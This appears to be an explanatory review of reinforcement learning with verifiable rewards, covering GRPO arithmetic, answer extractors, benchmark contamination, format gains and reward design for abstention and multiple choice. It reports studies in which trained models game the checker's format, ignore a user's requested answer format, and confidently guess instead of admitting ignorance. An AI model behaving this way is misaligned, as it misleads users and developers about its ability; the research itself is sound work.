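# Contamination and narrow answer formats in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

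## How training on checked answers works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a way of training language models on tasks, such as mathematics problems, where a program can tell whether an answer is correct. The model writes a response, the program compares the final answer with a stored key, and the result, usually 1 or 0, is the reward. Training then makes the rewarded responses more likely and the others less likely. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly released models, introduced the name. Its method adapted reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model trained on people's preferences grades each response, by replacing that second model with a checking function.

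The method is attractive mostly for practical reasons, since a checking program takes very little compute and gives the same answer the same score every time. It is also harder to game than a learned grader, but *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from this kind of training, says this holds only if the program checks for what the developers want. The method also needs tasks with checkable answers, which open-ended helpfulness mostly lacks.

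By 2026 RLVR had become a core stage in building large models. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, name DeepSeek's R1 and V4, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 as examples. Developers first applied RLVR to mathematics and to code, which a compiler and a set of test cases can check. They have since extended it well beyond these subjects. *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2026) trains agents to operate Atlassian's workplace software, using a program that checks the arguments and order of the agent's calls. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) rewards programs in Dafny, a language whose tools can prove code correct, and gives partial credit to code that builds but fails the proof. RLVR also suits logic puzzles, instructions with checkable constraints, factual questions that can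 be checked against a database, and games with a winner.

### One problem through one training step

GSM8K is a set of school word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. In the sample problem on its Hugging Face page, Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the solver must find how many she sold in all. The stored solution works through the sum (24 in May, then 48 + 24 = 72) and ends with four hash signs and the number 72. RLVR uses only that last number, as the answer key.

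The step begins with a prompt. In Oumi, an open-source training library, the prompt contains the problem and an instruction to think step by step and put the final answer after "####". This is a reporting convention, an agreed way to mark the final answer. Much mathematics training instead uses `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a box around the answer, and *Guided-RLVR* (2026) uses a pair of answer tags.

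Next the model responds to the same prompt several times, with some randomness in its choice of words so that the attempts differ. Each complete response is a rollout. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning models, used 16 rollouts per question, and the Dafny project used 8. Four are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose they end like this:

| End of the rollout | Extracted answer | Reward | Advantage |
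|---|---|---|---|
| 48 + 24 = 72. #### 72 | 72 | 1 | +1 |
| 24 in May, so 72 in all. #### 72 | 72 | 1 | +1 |
| 48 + 48 = 96. #### 96 | 96 | 0 | −1 |
| Natalia sold 72 clips altogether. | none | 0 | −1 |

Two pieces of code fill in the middle columns. The answer extractor finds the final answer in the response. In XTuner, another open-source library, it searches the last 300 characters for four hash signs followed by a number and keeps the last such number. The verifier then decides whether the extracted answer is correct, here by testing whether it matches the key character for character. A match earns 1, while a wrong answer or a response in which the extractor finds nothing earns 0. verl's *Quickstart*, the introductory guide to a widely used RL library, uses the same rewards for these three cases.

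The fourth rollout is correct but scores 0. XTuner's code also has a "flexible" mode, which takes the last number in the text and would give the same response a 1. The strict pattern also counts a full stop as part of a number, so from the correct answer "#### 72." it extracts "72.", which doesn't match "72" and scores 0.

Verifiers can reject correct answers and reward flawed solutions. Many use long lists of handwritten rules to recognise equivalent answers, but *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a study of such verifiers, notes that they can still reject "180 minutes" when the key has "3 hours". Because nothing checks the working, a response can also reach the right number by bad reasoning and receive the full reward, as Cobbe and colleagues observed in 2021.

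Some recipes reward format separately from accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 adds a format reward, weighted equally with the accuracy reward, when the model encloses its reasoning in designated tags. Sample code in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0.3 for any answer the extractor can find and 0.2 for using the word "Step" or "Therefore", so a wrong answer can receive up to 0.5 points.

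### From reward to update

A reward of 1 means little by itself. If the model solves a problem every time, another success is no reason to change anything. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, therefore compares each rollout with the others for the same problem. For $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

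$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

that is, its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. In the example the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, which gives the +1 and −1 in the table. With the flexible extractor the rewards would be 1, 1, 0 and 1. The unmarked answer would then move from −1 to about +0.58, and the wrong one would drop to about −1.73. DeepSeekMath itself took its rewards from a learned model, so GRPO does not depend on a checking program; RLVR simply feeds it ones and zeros.

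The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation makes advantages larger when a group is nearly all right or nearly all wrong. One success among eight rollouts gets an advantage of about +2.65, while each of the seven failures gets about −0.38. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the comparison gives no signal. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, drops such problems from the batch.

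The update changes the probabilities of tokens, the word fragments from which a model builds text. In this form of GRPO, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so the working, the hash signs and the number all become more likely or all become less likely. The fourth rollout's arithmetic is sound, but training makes it less likely because the rollout lacks the marker. A reward for correct answers can therefore also teach the model to write them in a particular format.

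Clipping limits these pushes. A batch of rollouts often feeds several updates, and after the first one the model differs slightly from the one that generated them. For each token, the algorithm computes the ratio of its current probability to its probability when it was sampled. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced clipping, sets a band for this ratio from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. When a token has a positive advantage, raising its probability stops improving the training objective once the ratio exceeds 1 + ε. When the advantage is negative, the same happens to lowering it once the ratio falls below 1 − ε. For example, if ε is 0.2 and a token with a positive advantage started at 10%, raising its probability above 12% doesn't improve the objective further. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that clipping limits only the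 incentive, so the ratio can still end up outside the band.

The effect of clipping depends on the training settings. DeepSeekMath made a single update per batch, when every ratio is exactly 1, so there was nothing to clip. DeepSeek-R1 split 8,192 rollouts into 16 smaller batches and updated on each in turn. In its first RL stage it set ε to 10, so the limit takes effect only when a token has become eleven times as likely. DeepSeek-R1 reports that a low ε cuts off the learning signal for many tokens and a high one can make training unstable. GRPO as first published also subtracts a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a reference copy of itself.

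RLVR reinforces a model's own responses, as Liu and colleagues stress, whereas supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate a given response word for word. A skill, habit or memory therefore has to appear in some rollout before RLVR can strengthen it.

### The same kind of program scores the benchmarks

After training, researchers compare the new model with the base model, the model before RL, on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Most benchmarks repeat the training loop without updating the model. The model responds, an extractor finds its answer, and a verifier compares that answer with the key. The score is the percentage of matches. Tulu 3 used its benchmark's answer-checking logic for the training reward on MATH, a set of competition problems. That logic looks for an answer in three places. Switching to it from a check that expected a single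 format sometimes raised reported scores by up to 10 points, without any change to the models.

Four benchmarks recur in this literature:

- GSM8K holds about 8,500 school word problems of two to eight steps, 1,319 of them reserved for testing.
- MATH-500 is a selection of 500 problems from MATH.
- AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition with 30 problems a year; researchers give the year, as in AIME 2024, because a model cannot have seen an exam set after its training data ended.
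- MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics, and often serves to test whether training on mathematics helps elsewhere.

The reported gains can be very large. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained with RL alone, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, or from about 5 of the 30 problems to about 23. Such a small benchmark is also a coarse measure, since each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.

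### Two ways to score higher without solving more

One source of error is the extractor, which can miss a correct answer because of its format. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) describes a question about a girl who runs 100 metres. The base model Qwen2.5-7B ends its response by stating in plain text that the correct answer is B, 5 m/s. A model that other researchers trained from it by RLVR ends with B in a box. Both are right, but an extractor that reads only boxes counts only the second.

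Measured with that extractor over 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science benchmark, RL raises accuracy by 30.6 points. When the same responses are scored with an extractor that accepts a stated answer in either form, the gain is 9.8 points. The other 20.8 points are format gain, the part of a score increase that comes from where or how the model writes its answers. Lyu chose the prompts and the box-reading extractor for this benchmark, so the 30.6 is not a figure that the trained model's developers published, but the comparison does show how much the choice of extractor alone can change a result.

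Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions, answers or solutions in a model's training data. It is hard to avoid in web-scale text because public code repositories store benchmark problems beside their solutions. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-7B only the opening of a MATH-500 question, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", which is not enough to solve it. The full question asks for how many such n the number 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. The model supplied the rest of the question verbatim, then worked out the correct answer, 7. Given the same opening, Meta's Llama3.1-8B produced a different question.

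Contamination means that test questions appeared in a model's training data, but the model may still get those questions wrong or work out the answers without recalling them. The score is misleading to the extent that the model recalls answers it could not otherwise have found.

A model's ability has really improved when it solves problems it used to get wrong, including problems that were never in its training data, and does so under any fair reading of its responses. The score only counts matches with the reference answers, so it can't distinguish this improvement from better formatting or greater recall of memorised answers. If a model rises from 250 correct out of 500 to 300, it may have learned to solve fifty more problems, begun to box answers it was already getting right, or become more likely to produce answers it had memorised. The fifty are most likely a mixture of these.

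The score alone can't separate recalled answers from the effects of format, and fixing one problem leaves the other in place. Lyu's more tolerant extractor removes most of the effect of the box, but the remaining 9.8 points could still include recalled answers. New questions rule out recall, but a box-only extractor would still miss unboxed answers. Formatting failures can also hide ability, as in work on tool-using agents cited by the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), where the underlying skill was still intact.

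Training on checked answers can produce real gains. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic expressions that no earlier training data could have contained. With correct rewards, its accuracy rose steadily, past the ceiling they had measured for the base model. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and inverted rewards quickly made the model worse. Long arithmetic is a narrow skill, so the result is little evidence of how much of any gain on MATH-500 or AIME is real.

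## How an exact-answer reward teaches one way of answering

A response earns the reward only if the answer extractor finds an answer in it and that answer matches the key. Measured accuracy is therefore a product, which Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, write in this way:

$$\text{accuracy} = q \times u$$

Here $q$ is the share of responses in which the extractor finds an answer, and $u$ is the share of those extracted answers that are correct. A model with $q$ = 0.5 and $u$ = 0.8 scores 40%. If training raises $q$ to 1 and $u$ stays the same, the score doubles to 80%. The average reward during training follows the same equation, so an increase in either $q$ or $u$ can raise it.

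The first factor can account for almost all of the improvement. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that already follows instructions, to give its GSM8K answers after four hash signs, then tested it on 500 newly generated arithmetic expressions. Accuracy rose from 1.0% to 98.8% when measured with an extractor that reads only the number after the hash signs, but only from 98.4% to 98.8% with one that falls back on the last number in the response. Before training, the model could already do the arithmetic but almost never put the result after the hash signs.

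### What one group of rollouts teaches

Suppose GRPO samples eight rollouts for one problem and the extractor reads only boxes. Six rollouts reach the right answer, but only three of them box it. The other two rollouts box a wrong answer. The rewards then have a mean of 3/8, or 0.375, and a standard deviation of about 0.484:

| Rollouts | Answer | Boxed? | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
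| 3 | correct | yes | 1 | +1.29 |
| 3 | correct | no | 0 | −0.77 |
| 2 | wrong | yes | 0 | −0.77 |

The correct answers without a box get the same advantage as the wrong ones. If the extractor had accepted all six correct answers, each correct answer would have had an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong answer an advantage of −1.73.

The advantages in this group add up to about +2.3 for the boxed rollouts and −2.3 for the unboxed ones, compared with about +1.5 for the correct rollouts and −1.5 for the wrong ones. By this crude count, the update reinforces boxing an answer more strongly than getting it right.

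In the equation, this group has $q$ = 5/8 and $u$ = 3/5. If the model learns to box every answer and its answers stay the same, $q$ rises to 1 and $u$ rises to 6/8, although the model has solved nothing new. A higher $u$ is therefore weak evidence of better answers when $q$ has also changed, because $u$ depends on which responses are boxed.

The reward pushes a model towards the box only when some rollouts have one and others don't. All the rewards are 0 when no rollout has a box, and they depend only on correctness once every rollout has one. The format should therefore change quickly once a model uses it some of the time, and then stop changing.

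### The format changes first

*MiMo* (2025), a report on a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, notes that in the first RL steps from the base model, the model mainly learns to suit the answer extractor, for example by boxing its answers. The report gives no figures for this. The team then tried teaching the format before RL with a small amount of SFT. That model started RL with a higher score, but after about 500 steps it had fallen behind the model that learned the format during RL. Teaching the format first evidently didn't help later learning, at least with that SFT data.

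In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for the same change inside a model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. Separately trained autoencoders number their features differently, so the researchers trained one autoencoder on activity from both Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and its later RL checkpoints. This let them follow each feature from the start of training to step 600.

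Only about ten features changed substantially, and the changes were largest near the model's output. The features that strengthened respond to arithmetic operators, the edges of typeset formulas and breaks between steps. The features that weakened respond to the things and units in the problem and to connecting text. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps.

To test whether these features matter, Du and colleagues added the strengthened ones to the untrained model's activity. The share of responses in the required answer format rose from 9% to 60%, and accuracy rose from 5.0% to 19.2% when only answers in that format were counted. The RL-trained model reached 53% and 17.5% on the same measures. When answers in any format were counted, accuracy was 27.5% for the untrained model, 33.3% with the added features and 30.8% after RL. These three figures are each uncertain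 by about eight points either way, so they don't show a difference.

After another 2,000 training steps, accuracy in any format had risen from 30.0% to 40.8%, and strict accuracy from 5.0% to 40.8%. So about 11 of the 36 points gained in strict accuracy came from better answers, which arrived later than the change in format. Removing features gave clear results only for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and was inconclusive at 3 and 7 billion, though RL strengthened similar features in the larger models.

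In one of their runs, the average response on training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9 while the reward stayed high, because the model had learned to write little more than a tagged answer. The same model still wrote solutions of normal length for GSM8K and MATH-500 test problems.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, found the clearest internal change at the final answer token. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity, to tell early checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B from late ones. The probe had an AUC of 0.93 at that token (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) but did little better than chance on the reasoning steps. This is consistent with a change in how the model reports answers, though greater confidence in the answer might produce the same result.

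### When the user asks for another format

A habit of boxing answers would do little harm if the model still used other formats on request. Chang and colleagues tested whether it would by training two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one with a reward for answers after hash signs and the other for boxed answers. Both versions trained on the same 7,377 GSM8K problems in the same order for 100 updates. The researchers then asked each version for each format on all 1,319 test problems. They repeated the comparison with five random seeds, which fix the random choices in a training run.

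A response complies if it gives an answer, right or wrong, in the requested format. Before training, the model complied with 95.45% of the requests for hash signs and 99.77% of the requests for boxes. The table gives the rates after training.

| Seed | Trained on hash signs, asked for hash signs | Trained on boxes, asked for hash signs | Change from 95.45% (points) | Trained on hash signs, asked for boxes |
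|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 99.70% | 60.12% | −35.33 | 99.62% |
| 84 | 99.85% | 25.63% | −69.83 | 99.77% |
| 85 | 99.70% | 97.95% | +2.50 | 99.55% |
| 86 | 99.92% | 59.51% | −35.94 | 99.62% |
| 87 | 99.92% | 21.08% | −74.37 | 99.92% |

In four of the five runs, training on boxed answers badly damaged the model's existing ability to give a hash answer when asked. In those runs, 3,082 responses lacked the requested hash answer, and 3,071 of these contained a boxed answer instead. The researchers also tried two other wordings of the request on 300 of the problems. The same four runs got worse under each wording, and the fifth, seed 85, improved.

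Training on boxes impaired the use of hash signs, but training on hash signs hardly affected the use of boxes, possibly because boxes were already the more familiar format. Box training also left the answers themselves mostly intact. The researchers measured how much the advantage of hash training over box training depended on the requested format. The difference averaged 42.7 points of accuracy with an extractor that reads only the requested format, but −0.2 points with Math-Verify, an open-source checker that searches the whole response. When asked for hash signs after box training, a model usually still put its answer in a box, where a person would find it but a program that looks only for hash signs would not.

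Nobody has explained why seed 85 behaved differently from the other runs, which had the same starting model, problems and settings. A developer who trained only once and got that result would conclude that the problem doesn't exist, so a single run is weak evidence about this risk either way.

### Changing only the marker

RL changes many things at once, including the style and length of the reasoning, so Chang and colleagues used SFT to isolate the effect of the marker. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 7,377 worked solutions in two versions, identical to the byte except that one ended with hash signs and the other with a box. The training prompts didn't specify a format. They measured each resulting model's preference as its strict accuracy when asked for hash signs minus its strict accuracy when asked for a box.

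The starting model's preference was −55.9 points, strongly in favour of boxes. Training on the hash-sign solutions moved it to +53.5, while training on the boxed solutions left it at −55.4. The results barely varied across three seeds. When prompted for a box, the model trained on hash signs gave no correct boxed answers in 2,000 responses per seed. Counting correct answers in any format, the accuracy of both trained models fell from about 70% to about 55%, so a model can acquire a strong format preference while its answers get worse. The experiment shows that the marker alone is enough to teach the preference under SFT, but it doesn't prove that RL teaches it in the same way.

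Another control used RL again but changed the reward. When the reward required hash signs, the 1.5B model's strict accuracy rose by an average of 62.7 points. When the reward accepted the correct answer wherever it appeared, the average gain was 7.3 points, with runs ranging from a loss of 10.4 to a gain of 21.9. The marker requirement therefore clearly accounted for most of the strict gain, but the size of any gain without it is uncertain. SmolLM2-1.7B, another small model, gained 31.2 points with the first reward and lost 0.8 with the second.

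The possible gain also depends on the answer marker. When the researchers asked for and rewarded hash signs, the 1.5B model's score on the test problems rose from 7% to 76%. With boxes, it rose from 69% to 76%. The final scores were nearly the same, but the gain with hash signs was about ten times as large because the model had rarely used them before. SmolLM2 was initially poor at using either format and gained about 30 points with each.

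### How much of the gain is better answers

Scoring the same responses with a tolerant extractor again separates the format gain from the rest. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, strict accuracy rose from 11.1% to 75.4%, while tolerant accuracy rose from 70.7% to 75.4%. The gain of 64.3 points therefore divides into 59.7 of format gain and 4.6 of better answers, a format share of 93%. Chang and colleagues made the same calculation for three other models:

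| Model | Strict gain (points) | Format gain | Tolerant gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 64.3 | 59.7 | 4.6 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct | 31.3 | 26.2 | 5.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 19.9 | 15.8 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.9 | 14.1 | −0.2 |

Small details can produce large format gains. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote a dollar sign between the hash signs and the number in 150 of its 1,319 responses, and the strict extractor couldn't parse any of those 150. Rephrasing the prompt raised the untrained 1.5B model's accuracy under the strict extractor from 11.1% to 54.4%, while its tolerant accuracy stayed at 70.7%. With that prompt, RL adds 20 points instead of 64.

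The split may not show the true gain in correct answers, because a tolerant extractor can take the wrong number from a response. The researchers therefore also had people read 625 responses from the models before and after training. Two annotators from outside the team first recorded each response's final answer without seeing the answer key. They then judged whether it was correct, and a third person settled disagreements.

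From these human judgments, the 1.5B model's estimated real gain on GSM8K was between 2.1 and 4.8 points, depending on how one counts a few unresolved responses. This is consistent with the tolerant extractor's 4.6 points, but the sample was small, and the 95% interval runs from a loss of 27 points to a gain of 30. By the same interval, the strict gain exceeded the real one by at least 34 points, and for SmolLM2 the difference was at least 7. The judgments therefore confirm that the strict score exaggerated the progress, but this sample can't establish whether the answers improved at all.

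Claims that RL teaches a model to solve new problems can contain the same error. Chang and colleagues sampled 256 responses per GSM8K problem from the 1.5B model before and after training. With the strict extractor, the trained model solved 49 problems that the untrained one never solved, and failed on 5 that the untrained one had solved. With Math-Verify, those counts were 3 and 10, a difference that could be chance. Du and colleagues took 29 problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before RL and right afterwards, and sampled the untrained model 64 times on each. It solved all 29 at least once, with an average success rate of 23.5% per attempt. In that case, RL made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, which is useful to anyone who wants a single answer but is not a new ability.

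### The right marker with the wrong answer

A model can also follow the requested format but put the wrong answer in it. Chang and colleagues gave MATH-500 problems to one of the 7B models they had trained on GSM8K to write its answer after hash signs, and asked for hash signs again. In 67 of the 500 responses, the model boxed the correct answer, then wrote a wrong one after the hash signs. The untrained model did this 3 times, and the version trained to box its answers did it twice. In one response the model correctly boxed −50 and then wrote "#### 50". In another it boxed 6 + 9i and then wrote "#### 69".

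GSM8K answers are plain numbers, while many MATH-500 answers are fractions, expressions or negative numbers. On the 180 problems whose answer isn't a non-negative whole number, the untrained model put bare digits after the hash signs 3 times, and the trained model did so 159 times. Correct answers after the hash signs on these problems fell from 87 before training to 13 after it. Training on GSM8K had probably taught the model to put digits after the hash signs, as well as to write the hash signs themselves. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers made the breakdown after seeing the results and not as a planned test.

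The measured overall effect of such training depends on the extractor. When the researchers asked for answers after hash signs on MATH-500, strict accuracy rose by 8.5 points, averaged over three seeds, but accuracy by Math-Verify fell in every seed, by 6.8 to 11.0 points. Human judgments also suggest a fall of 7 to 10 points, though their 95% interval runs from a loss of 33 points to a gain of 6. When the researchers asked the same models for boxed answers, accuracy by Math-Verify hardly changed. The models therefore seem to have kept their mathematical ability, with the problem arising in the last line of their responses.

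### Where the effect is small

Training on one answer format doesn't always interfere with the use of another. Chang and colleagues repeated the crossed test on OLMo-2-7B-Instruct with JSON and XML, which they chose because the model already followed requests for each format more than 97% of the time. Training on one format didn't reduce the use of the other in any of three seeds. The training format changed compliance by 0.3 to 0.7 points across the seeds, compared with an average of 47 points for hash signs and boxes in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

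A model can lose the ability to use a format it already knows well. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct followed 95% of the requests for hash signs before training, but lost most of that ability in two runs. The JSON and XML test changed both the model and the formats, so it can't show which change made the difference.

Format gains are small when the model already puts its answers in the format the extractor requires. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct boxed its answers to 89% of MATH-500 problems before any RL. Training it on MATH with a reward for boxed answers raised its score by 2.2, 1.4 and 0.0 points in three seeds, and the gains were nearly the same with a tolerant extractor. The experiments were limited to models with at most 7 billion parameters, and most runs lasted only 100 updates. Extending one pair of runs to 300 updates left the format effect about the same size but raised the gain measured with the tolerant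 extractor from 1.7 to 5.2 points.

### Other instructions

The evidence that RLVR weakens instruction following in general is thinner. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) built a test of 420 mathematics problems with added program-checkable instructions, such as avoiding commas or answering in Chinese. They trained four Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on about 40,000 competition problems and counted the responses that followed every instruction.

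All four models followed instructions less often after RL. Qwen2.5-7B dropped from 67 of 420 problems (15.95%) to 44 (10.48%). The other three dropped by two, four and eight problems, which could easily be noise, but they also followed very few instructions to begin with, so their scores had little room to fall. SFT on another model's long solutions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score more than RL did, to 7.86%, so training with checked rewards isn't the only cause of this loss.

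Response length may partly explain why models follow instructions less often after RL. Fu and colleagues continued RL on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with different limits on response length. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, the model followed instructions slightly more often than before (19.0% against 17.1%), but its average mathematics score fell from 36% to 29%. With 8,000 tokens, it followed instructions only 14.3% of the time, and its mathematics score rose to 40%. In Qwen3-32B, repeating the instruction at the end of the reasoning raised the rate of following it from 44% to 59% but lowered accuracy from 70% to 64%. An instruction seems to influence the answer less when thousands of tokens separate them. This would be a separate mechanism from the learned marker, which affected even short GSM8K solutions.

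Other studies provide context more than proof. *ReasonIF* (2025) found that open reasoning models follow instructions about the reasoning itself, such as which language to use, in fewer than 25% of cases. It compares finished models, so it can't show whether RL caused the failures. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) examines more broadly whether models can set aside conventions they learned in training when an instruction conflicts with them.

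### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

A reward for exact answers also gives no credit for "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of guessing correctly, a guess earns 0.1 on average and "I don't know" earns 0. In a GRPO group with one lucky guess and seven answers of "I don't know", only the guess has a positive advantage. Training then makes the guess more likely, although the other seven answers described the model's knowledge more accurately. Ordinary training sets also contain only questions with an answer, so they never include a case where declining is correct.

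In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured the result by testing models on competition problems that an AI model had rewritten to have no answer, for example by deleting a necessary fact. They told the models to box "I don't know." if they didn't know. One rewritten problem describes a row of consecutive whole numbers with one erased, but omits where the row begins. After ordinary RL, a model assumed there were eighteen numbers and confidently boxed 37.

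The researchers trained four models this way and tested them on three sets of unanswerable questions. After RL, the models declined to answer between 0% and 16% of the questions, and no more than 2% in most of the twelve combinations of model and question set. Shi and colleagues report that ordinary RL could cut the refusal rate by more than 80%.

They then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know." for those. The share of unanswerable school word problems that Qwen2.5-7B declined rose from 1% to 81%. On unanswerable factual questions, which were not part of the training, it rose from 1% to 94%. Two of the other three models improved about as much, with drops of up to five points on GSM8K. The fourth, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, hardly improved on the mathematical questions. Since the training method stayed the same, the original loss must come largely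 from what the reward and the problems left out. The new reward also has a narrow format, because the program recognises a refusal only if the box contains exactly "I don't know.", and a clear explanation that the problem lacks a fact earns nothing.

The loss also appears outside these experiments. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models on 20 datasets of questions with false premises, missing details or unknown answers. Fine-tuning for reasoning made models 24% worse on average at declining to answer, even in mathematics and science. Such fine-tuning can include training other than RLVR, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

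An obvious response is to charge for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $c$. A guess with a chance $p$ of being right then earns $p - c(1 - p)$ on average, so answering pays only if

$$c < \frac{p}{1 - p}$$

For a model that is right 70% of the time, the threshold is about 2.3. Training can push the model far toward answering or far toward declining. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, set up the same choice by rewarding "I don't know" instead of penalizing wrong answers. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had a success rate of about 70%, on school mathematics problems. When the reward for a correct answer was far enough above the reward for "I don't know", every run ended with the model still answering at least 60% of the test problems. When the difference was too small, every run ended with the model answering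 at most 20%, so it declined many problems that it could probably have solved.

GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation makes a moderate outcome harder to reach. *KARL* (2026), a study of how to train models to decline, found that fixed rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer often lead a model to decline every question. If seven rollouts on a hard question are wrong and one declines, the one that declines gets the same large advantage whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 or 0.01, because the division removes the scale. Even a tiny penalty therefore pushes the model strongly towards declining questions it never gets right, and the habit can spread to questions it could have answered. Bottman and Oblomkov left out this division in their training, and note that including it moves the threshold.

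A model that stops admitting ignorance may still hold the relevant information. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models register internally whether a problem can be solved but fail to decline when it can't. Bottman and Oblomkov found something similar in a logic task, where a model had to decide whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. They deliberately rewarded the verdict "derivable" even without a valid proof. When the reward for "not derivable" was too small in comparison, the model came to answer "derivable" almost every time. A probe they had fitted before RL could still read the correct verdict from the model's internal activity.

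## Choosing answer formats, checkers and rewards before training

Before training, a developer decides what kind of answers the problems have, how the extractor finds them, how the verifier compares them with the key, whether to reward format separately, and how varied the prompts are. Two kinds of error matter in all these decisions. A false negative is a correct answer that gets no reward, and a false positive is a wrong or missing answer that gets one.

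### Multiple-choice questions

Multiple choice is the easiest format to check, because the verifier only compares one letter with another. It also opens up existing exams in medicine, law and science. The drawback is that a model can pick the right letter without knowing why. If it guesses at random among four options, the chance that at least one of eight rollouts earns a reward is

$$1 - (3/4)^8 \approx 0.90$$

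With ten options, the chance that at least one of eight random guesses is correct is still $1 - (9/10)^8 \approx 0.57$. Rewarding a lucky guess also makes the model more likely to repeat the bad reasoning that came before it. If the answer were a free-form number, all eight guesses would probably fail and the model would learn nothing from them.

Models also get to the right letter by elimination. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, cover both routes with one formula. For a question with $n$ options,

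$$P(\text{right letter} \mid \text{wrong reasoning}) = (1-\lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight of random guessing, and $s$ is the chance that the model prefers the right option anyway, for example because the others look absurd. Multiplying the result by the share of responses with wrong reasoning gives the share of all responses that receive an undeserved reward. If 40% of responses contain wrong reasoning, $\lambda$ is 0.5, there are four options and $s$ is 0.6, the formula gives 0.425, so 17% of all responses receive an undeserved reward. With ten options and an $s$ of 0.1, the share drops to 4%.

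A developer can therefore add options or write better distractors (wrong options). Guo and colleagues tried both on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B, avoiding the newer Qwen2.5 because of concerns about contamination. Their questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question.

To test the effect of the number of options, they trained on the same 8,004 questions with two, four, six, eight or all ten options. On a ten-option test, Llama scored 58.6% after training with ten options and 52.4% after training with two. On a two-option test, the order reversed: it scored 77.0% after training with ten and 80.3% after training with two. Scores were generally best when training and test had about the same number of options, probably because the model adapts to the number it sees. Part of a gain on a four-option exam may therefore come from practice with four options.

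Generated distractors can supply the missing answer options. Expanding the two-option questions to ten options raised Llama's score on the ten-option test from 52.4% to 56.1% and Qwen2's from 46.7% to 50.7%. Distractors that each model generated for itself worked about as well as those from GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model.

To test the quality of distractors, the researchers kept only one wrong option per question. They measured its strength by how often the model chose it when it answered wrongly. These are the scores on the ten-option test:

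| Wrong options in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The weakest one | 49.4% | 39.9% |
| A random one | 52.4% | 46.7% |
| The strongest one | 53.2% | 47.0% |
| All nine | 58.6% | 50.1% |

Weak distractors clearly do harm. Models trained on them soon answered many questions correctly in every rollout, and their responses became shorter. Picking the strongest distractor instead of a random one added less than a point, so removing weak distractors is better supported than searching for the strongest ones.

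Guo and colleagues also had DeepSeek-V3.1 judge the reasoning in several hundred pairs of responses, and people verified its judgments. Increasing the number of options from two to ten cut the rate of undeserved rewards from 24.1% to 9.5%.

### Converting multiple choice to open questions

Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5 discard multiple-choice questions or convert them to open ones. Guo and colleagues object that this throws away the distractors, which experts wrote to catch particular misconceptions. Rewriting can also change a question's meaning, and a question that begins "Which of the following" makes no sense without its options.

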